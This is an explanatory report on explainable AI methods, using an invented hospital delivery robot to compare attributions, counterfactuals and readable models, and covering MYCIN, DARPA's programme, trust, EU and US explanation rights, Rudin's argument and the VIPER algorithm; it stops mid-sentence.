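# Explainable AI: Methods for Explaining an Agent's Decisions to People

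## What explainable AI is and what it is meant to achieve

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the set of methods that help people understand and check the decisions of an opaque AI system. The system might be a program that flags a tumour on a scan, a bank's model for granting loans, or a robot choosing a route. People who want the reasons for its output cannot get them from the system in a usable form.

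Neural networks are hard to explain because of how they are made. Engineers choose a network's general shape, a stack of layers of small arithmetic units, rather than writing its rules. A training procedure then adjusts the weights, the numbers that connect the units, until the outputs fit the training examples. Each unit adds up weighted signals from the layer below and applies a non-linear function to the total, and the next layer does the same to the results. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) traces the opacity of these networks to this nested, non-linear structure. The effect of one input depends on the values of many others, so no single weight represents a reason for the output.

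A black box is a model whose inner workings a person cannot follow, even with full access to it. An engineer can print out every weight and still not know why the network classified a patch of tissue as a tumour. Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that is very critical of the field, distinguishes models opaque to their own developers from models opaque to subject-matter experts or ordinary users.

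A readable model, which the literature calls "inherently interpretable", is simple enough for a person to follow directly. Examples are a short decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) and a linear model with few inputs, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Other models can only be explained post hoc, meaning that the explanation is computed after training, often with a second, simpler model.

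### A robot in the rain

One invented case will serve for comparing the methods. A hospital uses a delivery robot. The robot is an agent, meaning a system that observes a situation, chooses an action and usually goes on to act again. Its policy is the rule, learned or written, by which it picks an action in each situation. Here the choice lies between a short outdoor courtyard and a long indoor corridor, and it depends on three inputs, each 0 or 1: rain (R), low battery (B) and urgent parcel (U). The policy computes a score for the courtyard over the corridor,

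f = 1 − 4R + 2B + 2U + 2BU,

and the robot takes the courtyard when f is above 0. The constant 1 is a mild preference for the short way. Rain counts 4 against going out. A low battery and an urgent parcel each count 2 in favour, since the courtyard saves both power and time, and the last term adds another 2 only when both hold at once.

| Rain R | Low battery B | Urgent parcel U | Score f | Route |
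|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | courtyard |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | courtyard |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | courtyard |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 | courtyard |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −3 | corridor |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | corridor |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | corridor |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | courtyard |

Today it is raining, the battery is low and the parcel is urgent, so f = 1 − 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 3. The robot therefore goes out into the rain, and a nurse asks why.

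This robot isn't strictly a black box, because eight rows are few enough to read. But suppose the score is computed inside a trained network with many thousands of weights, and the nurse sees only the weather, the battery light, the parcel label and the route. The reader still knows the true rule, which people almost never know for a real network, and can check any explanation against it.

The nurse's question calls for a local explanation, which accounts for one decision. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. This robot always takes the courtyard in dry weather, but in rain it does so only if the battery is low and the parcel is urgent. Watching individual trips is a poor way to work out a global explanation. A nurse who has seen the robot on a few dry days, and again today, could reasonably conclude that it always takes the courtyard. That explanation fits every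 trip the nurse has seen, but it is wrong because rain alone gives a score of −3. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) makes the general point that a great many explanations, possibly infinitely many, will fit any finite set of decisions, but only one matches the process that produced them. The degree of that match is usually called faithfulness. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation sounds right to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

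Afroogh and colleagues extend this into an objection to all post hoc explanation. They argue that if the second, simpler model were completely faithful to the first, the first would itself be readable and would need no explaining. They conclude that a post hoc explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This does not seem to follow, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. The sentence about rain, battery and parcel is exactly true of the robot's routes, though it leaves out every number in the formula. The problem of unknown faithfulness is harder to answer, because nobody has the table for a real network and so people must find another way to check whether an explanation is true.

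### From MYCIN to the DARPA programme

People wanted AI programs to explain their decisions even before those programs became opaque. In the 1970s a group at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections. It was an expert system, meaning that its knowledge consisted of if-then rules taken from human specialists. Edward Shortliffe, one of the builders, added a command that displayed the rule in use, mainly to help find bugs. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the builders' history of the work, recounts how the group then saw that the same rule, put into English, would show a doctor why the program was asking for a piece of information.

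*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session with MYCIN's finished explanation facility. The program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. Three laboratory findings already hold, and if the infection did not come from the hospital, rule 37 gives strong evidence (0.8 on the program's scale) for one family of bacteria. If the doctor types HOW about any of those findings, the program shows the rule that established it or a reminder that the doctor supplied it earlier. The facility was fairly simple to build because MYCIN kept a record of each goal it had pursued and each rule it had tried, including why a rule had failed, and its rules used only 60 standard parts, each with an English template.

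These explanations described the program accurately but left a good deal out. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes Clancey's attempt to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule says not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. MYCIN could cite the rule but not the reason for it, because the program had no record that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. The order in which MYCIN considered rival hypotheses often reflected only the order in which somebody had typed in the rules.

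Neural networks lack even a list of rules. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha write that the old logical systems could supply a trace of their inference steps but were too brittle for the real world, while the newer learning methods build their own internal representations and perform far better but are opaque. The abbreviation XAI dates from a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and became common only when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, adopted it for its own programme.

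That programme ran from May 2017 to 2021. It paid eleven teams to build explainable systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. Its test problems involved either an analyst deciding which of a machine's recommendations to pursue or an operator sending autonomous vehicles on missions, so agents were part of the subject from the beginning. So were end users, whom Gunning and Aha define as people who depend on a system's decisions and so need to understand its rationale. Turek, who managed the programme in its later years, reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that about 12,700 people took part in its user studies.

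One of the eleven teams published the lessons it had learned. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports that many agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error, guided by a reward) looked highly capable but turned out to be extremely brittle and were poorly suited to explanation. It also reports that people in the team's studies formed "fantastically wrong" ideas of how an AI worked, which were hard to correct. Afroogh and colleagues criticise the programme for bringing post hoc explanation into the mainstream and treating readable models as an afterthought.

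### Four reasons for wanting explanations

Samek and Müller call for explanations where a single wrong decision can injure someone or lose a great deal of money. They do not ask for them where a mistake has little consequence, such as when a phone camera fails to detect a face or an online translation contains a grammatical error. They give four reasons why explanations are needed in the high-stakes cases.

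One purpose of explanations is to expose models that are right for the wrong reason. Samek and Müller call these "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed able to count around 1900. Hans was picking up the answer from the questioner's reactions, and got it right about nine times in ten. Their example is an image classifier that recognised horses by the copyright tag on the photographs. An ordinary test will not catch such a model if the test photographs carry the tag too.

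*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, including Samek and Müller, 2024) describes a later medical case, a classifier trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The team combined 2,597 X-rays from before the pandemic with 535 from a more mixed online collection of COVID-19 images. They built the classifier on PubMedCLIP, a model that other researchers had already trained on many medical images. It reached 88.6% accuracy, with both classes weighted equally. It classified every older image correctly, but in the mixed collection it raised a false alarm on 40% of the images without COVID. The error rates alone were enough to reveal this weakness. An explanation method then showed that PubMedCLIP treated pairs of COVID scans as similar because both had text printed on them.

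Even without an explanation, anyone who split the results by source would have found the false alarms, but they would have had to know the sources and think to check. The explanation didn't require source records, and it pointed to a cause that could be tested. Kauffmann and colleagues ran such a test on a related model, CLIP, which relied on a logo in the corner of the picture to identify garbage trucks. When they added the logo to every truck image, CLIP's accuracy at telling types of truck apart fell from 85.0% to 80.5%.

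Explanations can also yield new knowledge. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that an expert called "not a human move". The move decided the game, but onlookers understood its purpose only after seeing the play that followed. Samek and Müller argue that in the sciences, the pattern behind a prediction is often more valuable than the prediction itself. A biologist whose model predicts disease from genes mostly wants to know which genes the model uses. This is why scientists kept using linear models for so long, since these show directly how each input affects the prediction.

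Another reason to explain decisions is legal. Samek and Müller find a right to explanation in Articles 13, 14 and 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law. Someone refused a loan by a bank's system could ask why and check the answer for unlawful discrimination. Samek and Müller acknowledge that it was unclear how the right would work in practice.

The remaining reason is trust, by which Samek and Müller partly mean verification. A doctor who is given the grounds for a diagnosis can compare them with everything else the doctor knows about the patient. If a system acts without a doctor in between, somebody needs to establish beforehand that it is not a Clever Hans. Samek and Müller also say that explanations make people feel better even when they cannot check anything, as with a patient who has no medical knowledge, because being told the reasons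 brings the patient into the decision. This is probably true, but it is a problem that explanations can reassure people who cannot check them.

### Trust and warranted trust

A system is transparent if people can inspect its workings. Someone who can inspect them may still not understand them, as when a person is given a printout of a model's weights. Trust is a person's attitude toward the system, and people can trust a system that is not transparent and that they do not understand.

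Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, give the most useful definition of trust for this report. A person trusts a model when they believe it will keep to a stated contract, such as being accurate or not discriminating, and accept the risk that it will not. Trust therefore requires something to be at stake. A model is trustworthy if it is able to keep the contract. Either can exist without the other, so the paper also defines warranted trust, which is trust caused by the model's trustworthiness.

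Because the definition is causal, researchers can test for warranted trust by measuring how much people trust a model, making the model worse, and measuring again. If people's trust does not change, something other than the model's quality caused it. Jacovi and Miller's example is a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good models and good interfaces, so a user who judges by the interface will often be right, but would be just as confident in a bad model behind the same interface. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes a similar distinction, in which trust can be appropriate, meaning that it fits what the system can do, without being warranted.

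Suppose the hospital robot's battery sensor is stuck at "low" when the battery is actually full. With the true value B = 0, the score would have been 1 − 4 + 2 = −1, and the robot would have stayed indoors. The nurse might get one of two messages. "Fastest route chosen for your urgent parcel" is pleasant, plausible and likely to raise the nurse's trust. "Courtyard chosen because the parcel is urgent and the battery is low" is faithful, but a nurse who can see a full battery light will trust the robot less after reading it and perhaps call a technician. Anyone who scored explanations by the trust they produce would pick the first message.

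Raising trust is the wrong aim when a system errs, and nobody knows in advance when it will. Jacovi and Miller therefore restate the field's goal, saying that an explanation should raise trust in a trustworthy model and distrust in an untrustworthy one. DARPA's phrase "appropriately trust" suggests a similar goal. The desired behaviour is calibrated reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Asking people only how much they trust a system does not show whether their trust is warranted. Explanations can also mislead. Bigdeli et al. (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, warn of "fairwashing", where a selective explanation makes a biased model look fair, and they deny that a model is trustworthy just because it is explainable.

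Trust can also be warranted without an explanation. Jacovi and Miller compare a doctor who earns trust by citing respectable studies for a diagnosis, which the patient can recognise as sound reasoning, with one who earns it through a long record of correct diagnoses. Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer (2020) argue in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* that non-experts may have to settle for results, because a model that really captured something as complicated as cancer would be highly mathematical and have no simple translation into ordinary language. They point out that the politicians responsible for nuclear power stations cannot follow the physics either, yet the stations have run for decades.

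## Deciding who needs an explanation, what it must answer and what the law requires

The value of an explanation of an AI system depends on what the recipient has to do next. A developer has to find and fix a fault. A professional user, such as a doctor, a loan officer or the nurse with the robot, has to follow or overrule one decision, often within minutes. A regulator or an institution has to decide whether anyone should use the system at all. An affected person, such as a patient or a refused borrower, has to live with the result and may want to contest it.

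Samek and Müller give the example of a system that analyses patient data. A patient might get a simple explanation, such as that their blood sugar is too high. A doctor could use a more elaborate one, such as an unusual relation between several blood values. A hospital, or the FDA (the US agency that approves medicines and medical devices), would care more about the patterns the system has learned from many patients than about any one patient.

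They make a similar distinction for image classifiers. Ordinary users might get a smoothed picture that highlights the most relevant regions, whereas developers may need every pixel, including negative evidence (whatever counted against the decision). Leaving out negative evidence is a risky way to simplify. In the robot's case, it would remove the rain, which is why the nurse asked. "Low battery, urgent parcel" is accurate, but the nurse can't tell from it whether the robot considered the rain and went out anyway or has a broken rain sensor.

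Recipients also differ in how much of an explanation they can check. The robot's developer can run the policy again with other inputs, and the nurse can at least look at the battery light. A borrower who was refused a loan knows little beyond their own data and has to take the explanation on trust. A data protection authority can check it, because Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets the authority obtain from a company all the information it needs for its work.

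### Four questions about the robot

Most questions about an agent's decision are of four kinds, and each calls for a different type of explanation. Someone who asks why the agent did this needs an attribution, which gives each input a number measuring how much it counted for or against the decision. Someone who asks why it didn't do that needs a contrastive explanation, which compares the decision with that particular alternative. Someone who asks what would have changed the agent's choice needs a counterfactual, which is a changed version of the case in which the decision would have been different. Someone who asks what the agent does in general needs a global explanation.

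| Question | Type of explanation | Answer for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Why did it take the courtyard? | Attribution | Rain counted against the courtyard, but the low battery and the urgent parcel counted for it and outweighed the rain. |
| Why didn't it take the corridor? | Contrastive | In rain it takes the corridor if the battery is fine or the parcel can wait, and today neither is true. |
| What would have changed its route? | Counterfactual | A full battery or a routine parcel. Either one alone would have kept it indoors. |
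| What does it do in general? | Global | In dry weather it always takes the courtyard. In rain it does so only with a low battery and an urgent parcel. |

All four answers are correct, but they give different impressions of how much the rain mattered. In the attribution, rain counts heavily against the courtyard. It doesn't appear in the counterfactuals, because dry weather would only have raised the score from 3 to 7 and the robot would have gone outside anyway. The attribution is therefore what a nurse needs to check whether the robot noticed the rain, while the counterfactual shows that charging the battery could keep the next urgent parcel dry.

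Developers and regulators will often ask how a model makes decisions in general. Samek and Müller describe a method that answers this by grouping many local explanations. When researchers applied it to the horse classifier that relied on copyright tags, they found four strategies. Only one used the horse itself, together with its rider. The others relied on the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, or hurdles and other riding equipment.

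Some questions have no answer of any of these types. The nurse might ask why a low battery should ever send a robot out into the rain, or why it couldn't wait ten minutes for the rain to stop. The policy contains a weight for the battery but not the reason for that weight, just as MYCIN had a rule about tetracycline but not the medical reason for it. Waiting isn't one of the robot's options. Only the robot's designers could answer these questions, and perhaps not even they could if the robot learned its policy.

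### What people mean when they ask why

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviews research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. One of its main findings is that "why" questions are usually contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another. They often leave the other thing, which Miller calls the foil, unsaid.

The foil determines the answer. Suppose one nurse remembers that yesterday, also in rain and with an urgent parcel, the robot had a full battery and stayed indoors. When this nurse asks why it went out today, the answer is that the battery is low. Another nurse remembers that this morning, also in rain and with a low battery, the robot had a routine parcel and stayed indoors. For this nurse, the answer is that the parcel is urgent. Both answers explain the same trip under the same policy, and each is correct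 and complete for the nurse who asked but would not help the other nurse much. A system that has no information about the foil has to guess it or ask.

Miller's other main finding is that people don't want all the causes of an event. They select one or two, influenced by biases such as a preference for unusual causes. A short explanation therefore suits the nurse, but it suits an auditor less well, because the auditor is looking for causes that nobody chose to mention. A lender allowed to choose the one cause it reports can leave out the discriminatory one, which would be the fairwashing that Bigdeli and colleagues warn about.

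Much of the literature on explanation methods doesn't say which question a method answers. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, find the same pattern of argument in many papers. These papers point out that a model lacks some capability, usually "interpretability" or "explainability", then offer an algorithm that supplies it as a way to reach a goal such as trust. But researchers haven't agreed on a definition of interpretability or on criteria for when a method has provided it. The step from capability to goal is also weak, because people may understand an explanation and still not accept it as a justification, and they may trust a system without one.

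Renftle and colleagues propose starting from users' questions instead. They imagine Alice, whose spam filter has marked an email as spam, and list seven things she might ask. Some are about the filter, such as why it marked this email or whether it works like her old one. Another, what distinguishes spam from other email, is about email itself and would make sense even if no filter existed. Even the simplest question, "Why is this email spam?", is ambiguous. Alice might want a rule that would have predicted the result, such as that the filter sorts by the sender's domain. Or she might want an explanation of a known result, in which case it could be enough to find a few words whose removal would let the email through.

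Renftle and colleagues conclude that current algorithms can answer only versions of one question, which is how to represent the model as a simple function of "interpreted" attributes, or inputs whose meaning the user knows. This is trivial for the robot, because rain, battery and parcel are plain terms and the whole function fits in eight rows. If the robot received thousands of camera pixels, somebody would first have to translate them into "rain", and any simple rule would probably only approximate the policy. The researchers see translation and approximation as the field's two real challenges.

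Their objection seems right, and it has a practical use. Anyone with access to the robot can test a promise to name a single change that would have altered its route, which they couldn't do with a promise of interpretability. Their one core question may be slightly too narrow, though, since a developer can find a counterfactual just by running the model on changed inputs, without a simple function that stands in for the whole model.

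### The right to an explanation in European law

Samek and Müller left open how the European right to explanation would work in practice. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since settled much of this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025), a dispute over a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. The judgment is the most important legal text on the subject so far.

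A phone operator refused a customer, identified in the judgment as CK, a contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company objected that the logic was a trade secret. It had told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough. The company still provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so.

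CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included the data used (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the other information. The court had good reason to want a check, because the information CK had received showed her credit standing as very good, although the actual assessment had led to a refusal.

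The CJEU based its answer on Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The court read this as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, part of the preamble, and the court used that recital to interpret the article. Its main argument was that people need to understand the reasons for an automated decision to make full use of their right to contest it under Article 22(3).

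The CJEU also held that a company can't comply just by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from giving an explanation. The CJEU suggested that, in a case like CK's, it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the judgment doesn't use the term.

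The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation must be faithful to the calculation the company really used. If the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described to CK, the company had to explain how the real result came about. The duty to be intelligible comes from a different article, 12(1), and the two duties can conflict, since a company can usually make an explanation more intelligible by leaving things out.

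The CJEU held that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had denied access as a rule where it would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU held that a member state can't fix the outcome in advance. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the comparison scores on the expert's list. The authority or court can therefore check the explanation against the real calculation, even if the person who received it can't.

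### Scores, loans and the AI Act

The phone operator, not Dun & Bradstreet, refused CK the contract. Dun & Bradstreet could say that it had only supplied a score and decided nothing, and the operator could say that it didn't know how the score arose, which could have left CK with no one to ask. The CJEU had closed this gap in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract. The CJEU had paused CK's case to wait for this ruling. The Vienna court then maintained its questions because the ruling did not settle how much a company must explain.

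The GDPR right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a borrower may fall outside it if a loan officer seriously weighs the score together with other things. Article 18(8) of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, reproduced on the legal website Lawplayer, goes further for consumer loans. It applies whenever the creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The consumer can then demand human intervention from the lender, including a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment and of its logic and risks. As part of this intervention, Guillem Izquierdo's *Los derechos del consumidor* also lists the rights to express one's own point of view and to have the assessment and its outcome reviewed. The rules are only a few weeks old, since member states have to apply them from 20 November 2026, according to Skadden's *EU and UK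 Drive Consumer Loan Reforms To Boost Protection* (2025).

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers more than credit. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when an organisation bases a decision about someone on the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to all but one category of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include systems for employment, education, law enforcement and assessing people's creditworthiness.

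The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act is broader than the GDPR right because it applies even when a human takes the final decision. But it applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. According to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, this restriction may limit its practical impact beside the GDPR.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, even though the EU postponed much of the Act in July 2026. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the rules on classifying high-risk systems, and the requirements for such systems, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems covered by Annex III. Those rules are all in Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX and keeps the Act's general starting date. The right probably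 has little effect yet, because it depends on a system being high-risk and the classification rules don't apply until December 2027.

Another provision may weaken the Article 86 right for longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems on the market before the Chapter III date only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would exempt a bank that keeps an old scoring system unchanged, and the people it refuses would have no right under Article 86. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Both points are inferences from the wording, and a court could disagree.

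None of these rights helps the nurse, because the robot's choice of route isn't a decision about a person and uses no personal data. The law gives a right to an explanation to the people a decision affects, so professionals who work with a system every day depend on what its developer provides.

### Refused credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

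The official commentary on Regulation B says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must give the actual reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness, but needn't describe how that factor counted against them. A notice may therefore say "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. This is much less than the procedure and principles that the CJEU requires, though it is closer to the one or two selected causes that, according to Miller, people want.

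The commentary also lets lenders choose how to select the reasons. One accepted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and another uses the average for all applicants. In explainable AI terms, the lender is choosing a baseline, the reference input that a method compares with the actual one. The two methods can give the same applicant different reasons, and both sets are lawful.

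### Whether technical explanations meet these duties

Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber argued in 2026 that technical explanations do not meet the legal duties, and so did Górski. The legal texts support this view in several respects. The CJEU requires an explanation of the principles actually applied, but a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, can give the same answers using different principles. An attribution gives a number for each input but does not describe a procedure. Article 86 also requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision, and no calculation on a model can show whether a loan officer considered the score or refused the loan without thinking about it.

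In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC makes the related demand that explanations under Article 86 should enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. To do so, a borrower needs to be able to recognise a mistake, and a correct list of the most influential inputs may not be enough for that.

The best reply is that these duties fall on companies, and the judgment does not require them to use a method's raw output as the explanation. A company can use attributions to find out which data mattered, explain the result in plain words, and add the facts about its own procedure that no method can compute. The CJEU also suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, which is information that existing methods do produce.

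However, a counterfactual probably shouldn't be enough by itself. If the nurse hears only that the robot would have stayed indoors with a full battery, which is true, she or he may wrongly conclude that a low battery always sends it out into the rain, even with a routine parcel. A refused customer has a worse problem, because there are usually several counterfactuals and the company chooses which one to report. If a credit score depended on sex, a refused woman couldn't use the fact that a man with the same data would have got the contract as advice, but she would need it to complain of discrimination. The company is unlikely to volunteer this fact. A data protection authority with access to the real calculation could find it if somebody asked the authority to look.

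## Choosing between a model people can read and a black box explained afterwards

A company that must explain the procedure it actually used can do so more easily if people can read that procedure. Before picking an explanation method, developers must therefore choose between building a readable model, whose workings are the explanation, and building whichever model performs best and explaining it afterwards.

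### Models that people can read

In a decision tree, each path of questions ends at a leaf, which holds the decision. The robot's policy fits into a tree with three questions. If it isn't raining, the robot takes the courtyard. If it is raining and the battery is fine, it takes the corridor. If it is raining and the battery is low, it takes the courtyard for an urgent parcel and the corridor for a routine one. This is the robot's global explanation in the form of a tree, and it gives the right route in all eight states.

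A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a person reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. A scoring system is a linear model with a few weights, all small whole numbers. Doctors use such systems to estimate risks. A scoring system for the robot could start at 1, subtract 4 for rain, add 2 for a low battery, add 2 for an urgent parcel, and choose the courtyard if the total is above 0. It omits the extra 2 that the real policy adds when the battery is low and the parcel is urgent, yet it also gives the right route in all eight states.

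Additive models are more flexible because they replace each weight with a curve, so a patient's risk might stay flat until age 50 and then climb. They still add up one separate contribution per input. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls them highly interpretable as long as they are simple enough.

### Three tests of readability

No type of model is readable in every case. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes three things people may mean when they call a model transparent, and each can serve as a test of readability.

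One test of a model's readability is whether a person can simulate it, which means working through every calculation from inputs to output in a reasonable time. Decision trees complicate this test because each decision uses only one path through the tree. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves needs ten questions per decision, so a nurse could check a single trip by hand without knowing how the robot behaves in general.

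Another test of a readable model is whether a person can find a meaning in each of its parts, such as its inputs, its weights or the questions in a decision tree. The question "Is the battery low?" has a clear meaning. Weights can fail the test even when they look clear. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

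The last is whether people understand the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a single solution, but nobody can give a similar guarantee for deep networks.

Lipton concludes that a linear model with very many inputs, an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### Rudin's case for readable models

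*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument against explaining black boxes. Rudin wants developers to use readable models for decisions such as bail, medical treatment and credit. She argues that post hoc explanations are unreliable and that black boxes are usually unnecessary.

On the first part, Rudin makes the same objection as Afroogh and colleagues, that a completely faithful explanation would make the black box redundant. She adds that an explanation which agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the explanation relies on the same factors as the model. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica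 fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal record, so a model can use race to approximate COMPAS's scores even if COMPAS doesn't use it.

Rudin compares COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors, with a list of three rules that a program called CORELS learned from data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On records from Broward County in Florida, the two had similar error rates. COMPAS also needs so many entries that if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all questionnaires will contain an error.

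This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, without machine learning. Rudin thinks people could read the model if its owner published it. The comparison therefore suggests that secrecy and 130 questions added no accuracy, but it doesn't show that three rules can match a large neural network.

Her other examples are more relevant. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to build a black box and then explain it, and a readable additive model performed just as well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading its models, because this exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose.

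Rudin also suggests why readable alternatives should often exist. A limited amount of data usually leaves room for many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set, and a large and varied set probably includes a readable one. Finding it can be hard. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the accuracy a developer would give up to have one rule fewer. With λ = 0.01, a rule stays in the list only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. CORELS found the best possible list for the Broward County data in under a minute, but such searches are very slow in the worst case.

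Later tests on tables of data mostly support Rudin. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. No method was consistently best for yes-or-no predictions, so a developer should try several before giving up on readable models. But *XNNTab* (2025) reports that a neural network designed to be interpretable beat the classic readable models on nearly every dataset in its tests, which suggests that those models lose some accuracy. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) modified a large network so that it shows how much weight each known case had in a prediction. The modified network averaged 82.9% accuracy on 55 datasets, compared with 83.1% for the original. A person can see which past cases affected the prediction, but not why the network scored them as similar.

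Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions the law should forbid a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker proposal is that anyone who introduces a black box must report how accurate the readable models were. The weaker rule seems easy to justify, because it puts little burden on developers, and without it nobody outside the company can know whether the black box was necessary.

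### Tasks without a good readable model

Rudin's examples are all tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. A single pixel has no such meaning, and she accepts that a short list of pixels would explain nothing. For images, she suggests a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs, so that it identifies a sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Such networks have been about as accurate as ordinary ones. (Concept bottleneck models, which first predict features that people have named, are a related idea.) But a network still calculates the resemblance, so a person can follow only the last step. For language, no readable model comes close to the abilities of large language models.

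The evidence is mixed for agents that control machines. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained about 40,000 simple policies to imitate neural networks. The simple policies almost always matched the networks on classic control problems, but none could solve Seaquest, an Atari game whose state they received as 180 numbers.

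### Extracting a readable policy with VIPER

Those simple policies illustrate a middle way, which is to train a network and then fit a readable model that imitates it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 34 works that do this for agents, half of them using decision trees, and 54 that learn a readable policy directly.

The obvious method is to record what the network does and fit a tree to the recording. This often works badly for agents. The tree makes a small mistake, the mistake leads to a situation that the network would never have got into, and the recording has no example of what to do there. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deal with this problem in an algorithm called VIPER:

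1. Let the network control the agent for several runs. Record every state it reaches and the action it chooses.
2. Draw a training set from these examples, picking states more often if a mistake there would be costly, and fit a decision tree to it.
3. Let the tree control the agent and record the states that the tree reaches. For each one, ask the network what it would have done.
4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones and fit a new tree as in step 2.
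5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, then keep the tree that performs best in testing.

The weight of a state s is

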